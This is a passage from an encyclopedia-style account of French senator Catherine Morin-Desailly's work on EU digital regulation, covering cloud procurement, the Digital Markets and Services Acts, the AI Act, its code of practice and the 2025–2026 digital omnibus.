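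Graded access still requires age checks, and it may require additional ones, since a platform has to know that the person giving consent is the parent. To protect privacy, an outside service could confirm a user's age without learning which site the user wants to visit, and the site would receive only a yes or no. Lawmakers would still have to decide who may run such a service, what it may keep and who inspects it. Euronews' *L'UE veut protéger les enfants en ligne* (2026) also raises the concern that European plans could exclude disabled people, migrants and people without papers. Independent trials could measure how often checks fail and whom they turn away, but only a court can decide whether the legal safeguards are sufficient.

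Under the Digital Services Act, platforms generally answer to the authorities of the country where they are established, often Ireland, while the European Commission supervises the special duties of the largest ones. The Act requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection for minors but sets no minimum age. The Council of State proposed that France forbid minors to use social networks and that the Commission make platforms enforce the rule.

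The Commission accepted that reading in January 2026. But on 6 July it found that the French bill would encroach on the Act, according to Satellifacts' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026). Later that month it stressed that individual states could not currently require platforms to check ages, as Meineck (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission bremst Macron*. A national ban addressed only to children could therefore be lawful but have almost no effect.

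Morin-Desailly had warned in March that the Court of Justice might not accept even the Commission's January reading, because the Act itself contains no age limit. A judgment from that court would settle what France may do under the present rules, but new European legislation could make the question irrelevant. According to Euractiv, in September the Commission was preparing an "EU Kids Act" with restrictions for under-15s and parental consent from 13. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action* thinks the French decision is unlikely to stop it.

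## European work on platforms, data and artificial intelligence

Apart from protecting minors, most of Morin-Desailly's digital work after she gave up the committee chair in 2020 concerned large foreign technology companies. She worked on what the French state buys from them, what European law requires of them, and who enforces that law.

### Cloud services and public purchasing

In *Souveraineté numérique*, a March 2021 article for the French cybersecurity forum CyberCercle, Morin-Desailly (2021) criticised the health ministry for letting Microsoft host the Health Data Hub, a national platform that gathers health records for research. She said the ministry's excuse was that no other company could do the job. She listed similar deals: Cisco trained the state's network engineers, the education and defence ministries had agreements with Microsoft, and Google was helping to fund a public training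 scheme.

Her main remedy was for the state to buy from innovative small firms in health, energy, the environment and transport, rather than develop technology itself or scatter money through industrial plans that mostly helped large groups. Her model was the American Small Business Act of 1953, which she credited with helping young companies win their first government contracts. She cited Tesla as an example of the results, but it owed more to a federal loan and to tax credits for its customers than to government orders. SpaceX, which grew on NASA contracts, would have been a better example.

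She also praised the German authorities for making American companies build data centres in Europe, although she herself had warned in 2013 that storing data in Europe did not keep it from American agencies.

By 2023 she was applying a stricter test, based on ownership. That year the government introduced a bill to "secure and regulate the digital space", with measures on online pornography, harassment and competition between cloud providers. Morin-Desailly chaired the Senate's special committee on the bill, according to *Rapport sur le projet de loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l’espace*, by the committee's two rapporteurs, Chaize and Hervé (2023). On 5 July she and Patrick Chaize proposed an amendment covering health data, legally protected secrets and data the state needs for essential tasks such as national security. Under the amendment, public bodies could entrust these only to a cloud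 provider based in the European Union. No single shareholder from outside the Union could own more than 24 percent of the provider, and all such shareholders together could own no more than 39 percent.

According to the Senate's record of the debate, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, agreed with the amendment's aim but asked Morin-Desailly to withdraw it. Its ownership limits were those of SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's label for cloud providers, which the government was already telling ministries to use for sensitive data. Barrot said that European governments were negotiating a common certificate to replace the national ones, and that a French law would feed some governments' suspicion that France wanted to impose its label on every company in Europe. He added that small providers could hardly afford experts in foreign surveillance law. Morin-Desailly answered that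 she preferred a law to a government circular, and the Senate adopted the amendment against his advice.

When the Sénat (2023) announced the vote on the whole bill, she called it an ambitious first step, "but a first step only". The final law of May 2024 kept the principle that state bodies must shield their most sensitive data from foreign authorities, but dropped the percentages and left the detailed criteria to a decree.

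France did not get what it wanted in Brussels either. In January 2026 the Commission proposed new cybersecurity rules with no ownership test for the top level of certification, so American providers could qualify. Barrot therefore seems to have gained little by being cautious, though nothing suggests that a stricter French law would have persuaded the other governments.

A harder objection is that European providers would have to build much of the capacity before they could fill public orders, even though those orders would bring them revenue. Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs the public investment bank Bpifrance, told the European affairs committee in April 2026 that catching up with the American cloud companies would take enormous amounts of capital and industrial groups that Europe does not have. The same month, the Commission awarded four European suppliers 180 million euros to provide cloud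 services to EU institutions. One of the four works with S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google.

### The platform laws of 2022

Morin-Desailly and the Socialist Florence Blatrix Contat were the European affairs committee's rapporteurs on the draft Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which the Commission had proposed in December 2020.

The Digital Markets Act addresses the market power of "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator has to prove that a company's conduct distorts the market, which can take years. The Act instead sets gatekeepers' duties in advance. In *Rapport d'information sur la proposition de règlement sur les marchés numériques (DMA)*, Morin-Desailly and Blatrix Contat (2021) supported this approach and asked for a faster and broader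 law. Their proposals became a Senate resolution on 12 November 2021 (Sénat, 2021).

The senators got more of what they wanted on the Act's scope than on how quickly it would work. The final Act covers web browsers and voice assistants, which the draft had left out, and forbids gatekeepers from designing interfaces that manipulate users' choices. The senators wanted companies to declare within one month that they had reached the size thresholds. The draft allowed three months, and the Act allows two. They also wanted gatekeepers to comply within three months, but the Act gives them six. For emergency measures, they proposed requiring "serious and immediate" harm, as in French law, but the Act requires the harm to be irreparable.

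They also wanted a company to count as a gatekeeper only if it offered at least two core services, or one core service and a secondary one such as advertising. They meant to capture "ecosystems" of linked services, but a company that dominated a single market might have escaped the law. The Act does not include this condition.

Blatrix Contat and Morin-Desailly's report on the Digital Services Act, *Rapport d’information sur la proposition de législation européenne sur les services numériques*, came out on 8 December 2021. The Sénat's *Résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* followed on 14 January 2022. The Union's rules on liability for online content dated from 2000. According to the Sénat's summary of the report, courts had since stretched them to cover social networks and online marketplaces, which the legislators had not had in mind. The two senators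 considered the rules out of date, but the Union kept the central one, that a platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about. The new Act added duties, and the largest platforms must now assess and reduce the risks their services create. Morin-Desailly had wanted to reopen the liability rule since 2018, so for her this was a partial success at best.

### The AI Act and the code of practice

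On 30 March 2023 Morin-Desailly published a report on the draft AI Act with André Gattolin, Cyril Pellevat and Elsa Schalck. The report led to a Senate resolution on 9 May. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as policing, education and border control.

The senators supported this structure, including the bans, the exemption for military systems and the "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The Sénat's 2026 review of its European positions also lists their complaints. They regretted that the draft did not deal with mass surveillance by private companies that feed huge amounts of data to their algorithms. They wanted a longer list of high-risk uses, conformity checks for all AI systems, and a requirement that providers verify that data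 had been obtained lawfully before using it. They also objected to the Commission's power to adjust the definition of AI.

Parliament and the member states wrote the definition into the Act itself, as the senators wanted. They did not extend conformity checks beyond high-risk systems or adopt the general duty to verify data. Instead, the Act requires companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

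A voluntary code of practice was to spell out what the copyright policy involved. Its third draft, of March 2025, required companies only to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirate sites and to keep their models from memorising protected works. Morin-Desailly and the Socialist Karine Daniel wrote an opinion against this draft, which the European affairs committee sent to the Commission on 14 May. They wanted the data summary to include at least a list of the web addresses a company had collected data from and the dates of collection, with no simpler version for small firms.

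The Commission replied that the code was a voluntary compromise and that the summary had to respect trade secrets. Under its final template, companies list the most heavily used web domains, and small firms can list fewer. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed the code, while Meta refused. A full list of addresses would help authors find out whether a company had used their work, but it would also show competitors how the company had built its data set, a drawback to which the senators gave little weight.

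### Strict enforcement, 2025

By early 2025 the main laws were in place, and the American government and large technology companies were pressing the European Union to soften them. Didier Marie and the Socialist group proposed a resolution calling for strict enforcement. Morin-Desailly and Blatrix Contat examined it for the European affairs committee in report no. 444 of 13 March, and the resolution became final on 18 April.

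The Senate asked the Commission to use its powers "intransigently". It complained of slow investigations into TikTok and X, doubted that fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover would deter such companies, and wanted the Commission to be ready to suspend a service that broke the rules. It also asked for independent audits, closer control of algorithms and a right for users to connect different social networks. Finally, on industrial policy, it wanted public buyers to be able to prefer European suppliers in strategic sectors and the Union to double its research budget.

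In its 2026 review, the Senate put this resolution among its five least successful. It was satisfied with the Digital Markets Act, but credited it with fines that the Commission had imposed under ordinary competition law: 2.95 billion euros on Google and, in a separate case, almost 800 million on Meta. Of the fines the Senate cited, only those of 500 million euros on Apple and 200 million on Meta came under the Act. Those two decisions came days after the resolution became final, but the investigations had begun in 2024, so the Senate did not cause them.

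The Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, but the Senate still judged the Act's results poor. The Commission has proposed 175 billion euros for research in 2028–2034, close to the doubling the senators wanted, although governments and the European Parliament have to agree on the budget. It had not proposed a European preference for digital purchases.

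### The digital omnibus

The Commission reopened these laws on 19 November 2025 with the two-part digital omnibus. One part amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR, the Union's data protection law, as well as other rules on cookies, data and cybersecurity.

The Commission was following Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who had argued in a 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe should simplify and harmonise its digital rules so that its companies could innovate. Many of the rules could be simplified. After a single cyberattack, for example, a company may have to notify several authorities, each with its own form and deadline. Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *Rapport d’information sur l’omnibus numérique européen*, largely agreed that the rules needed simplifying. They even thought that one law could have covered what the AI Act, the Digital Services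 Act and the Digital Markets Act cover separately.

The two senators tabled their resolution on 13 May 2026. The culture committee adopted it almost unchanged, and it became the Senate's position on 19 June. It came too late for the AI part, because negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states had reached a deal on 7 May. The data part was still open in May, when governments were holding technical talks and negotiations with the Parliament were not due to start before July.

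Duties on high-risk AI systems were to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards on how companies should comply. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, and by final deadlines at the latest. The negotiators kept only the deadlines: 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical imaging equipment. The Senate accepted this change, and the senators preferred fixed dates because companies can plan around them.

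The senators also welcomed relief for growing companies, which they hoped would keep successful start-ups in Europe. Small firms already had lighter paperwork and lower penalties under the AI Act, and the omnibus extends both to firms with up to 749 employees, within financial limits. Companies may need this relief less urgently than that suggests, since France Digitale, which represents 2,000 digital companies, told the senators that its members liked it but had not particularly expected anything beyond the postponement and had already begun preparing for the Act.

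The deal bans "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban, but France and other states had asked for it. The Senate's *Résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2026) supports the ban and regrets that the negotiators dropped a similar one for images of child abuse. The Senate also wanted to forbid any AI practice that harms people by exploiting their vulnerabilities or that offends human dignity. The AI Act already covers much of the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and Morin-Desailly and Daniel admitted in their report that a general ban on practices that offend human dignity might be disproportionate and too unpredictable.

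The negotiators postponed the duty to mark AI-generated content by four months, from 2 August to 2 December 2026. The senators, who mistakenly called it a six-month delay, regretted it on behalf of both authors and users.

The senators objected more strongly to the new powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission wanted the Office to have sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines, so that all 27 countries would apply the Act consistently. The French data regulator CNIL pointed out that nobody could act if the Office chose not to. The senators proposed letting national authorities open a case but requiring them to hand it over if the Office wants it. This is one of their best suggestions, because it would close the gap and keep most of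 the consistency the Commission wanted.

The data part of the Commission's proposal would create a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents, run by ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency. The French cybersecurity agency warned that a single database of Europe's security weaknesses would be an obvious target and very hard to protect. The senators suggested using the same reporting form and deadline under all the existing laws. That would cut much of the work, though companies might still have to send the form to several places.

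The most important dispute is over the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would be personal data for the company, and the GDPR would apply to its use of them, only if it had a means of identifying the patients that it was reasonably likely to use. The Commission said it was only writing recent judgments of the Court of Justice into law. The Union's data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the proposal went further than the Court had.

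Morin-Desailly and Daniel feared that companies would escape the law by declaring that they did not intend to identify anyone. This is their weaker argument, because the proposed test, as they describe it, depends on a company's means and not on its intentions. Their stronger argument was that the records could change status if the company later obtained another data set that revealed who the patients were, or passed the records to a firm that already had one. By then the records would have circulated without protection. In April 2026 the member states' draft moved towards the senators' view. France was already arguing for that view, so the Senate was reinforcing its government's position.

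The Senate did accept some changes to the GDPR. It agreed that companies should have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and it welcomed common templates for assessing privacy risks.

### Who gains from looser rules?

The Commission presented the omnibus as help for European companies. Morin-Desailly and Daniel replied that relaxing the rules also helps the American and Chinese giants, which are subject to them too. Both can be right, depending on the measure. Paperwork costs a company of 50 people proportionally far more than it costs Google, so cutting it for small firms favours them, and many are European. But more freedom to use personal data is most valuable to the companies that hold the most of it.

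The senators make their strongest case on cookies. The Commission wanted people to set their preferences once, in the browser, instead of answering a banner on every site. But American companies make the main browsers and would control the settings, while European news sites that depend on advertising would lose income. The Commission also proposed moving most cookie rules into the GDPR, under which the authority in a company's home country, often Ireland, takes the lead. The CNIL has imposed nearly a billion euros in cookie fines since 2020, and it estimated that France would have lost about 90 percent of that under the proposed system. France has a financial interest in making this argument, but the lost fines do indicate which companies would have a new regulator.

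Neither side could show who would gain from the package as a whole, because the Commission published no impact assessment. Figures on compliance costs by company size, and on how much European developers would use the new freedoms, would answer much of that question.

Morin-Desailly does not think strict rules are enough to create European competitors. In the introductory statement to their *Proposition de résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen*, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) wrote that without an industrial policy, including a European preference in public purchasing, multiplying European regulations was "doomed to failure". Her case for strict enforcement therefore depends partly on a purchasing policy that the Union has not adopted.

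### Her concerns about AI

In these texts Morin-Desailly worries first about rights. She fears that AI systems will use data on health, religion or ethnic origin in ways that lead to discrimination. But a developer who wants to check whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups equally may need to know the applicants' ethnic origin. She and Daniel accept such checks where they are strictly necessary, and suggest that developers should first have to show that artificial or anonymous data would not be adequate.

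She had already raised her concern about dependence in the "digital colony" report. According to the Senate, American companies hold 83 percent of the European cloud market and have developed 73 percent of AI models since 2017.

She has also come to worry about regulatory capture, in which officials who rely on an industry for information end up serving its interests. She and Daniel saw signs of this in the postponement of the high-risk duties. The postponement is weak evidence of capture, since the standards really were late and both of them supported it. The missing impact assessment and the hurried negotiations are better grounds for suspicion.

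Culture remains her most concrete concern. She backed a bill to help authors and publishers who suspect that an AI company has used their work but cannot see its training data. The Senate passed it on 8 April 2026. If there are signs that a company used a work, a court would presume that it did, and the company, which has the records, would have to prove otherwise. But proving that a work is absent from billions of documents could be costly, especially for a smaller company such as Mistral.

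Morin-Desailly has not given comparable attention to the loss of human control over advanced AI. In October 2025 another senator, Vanina Paoli-Gagin, put forward a proposal on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The 2026 resolution begins by listing dangers, including threats to dignity, privacy and equal treatment, and "hybrid and systemic risks" to member states, but it does not list systems that escape human control. The code of practice covers loss of control in its safety chapter, but Morin-Desailly and Daniel's 2025 opinion on the code concentrated on copyright and transparency.
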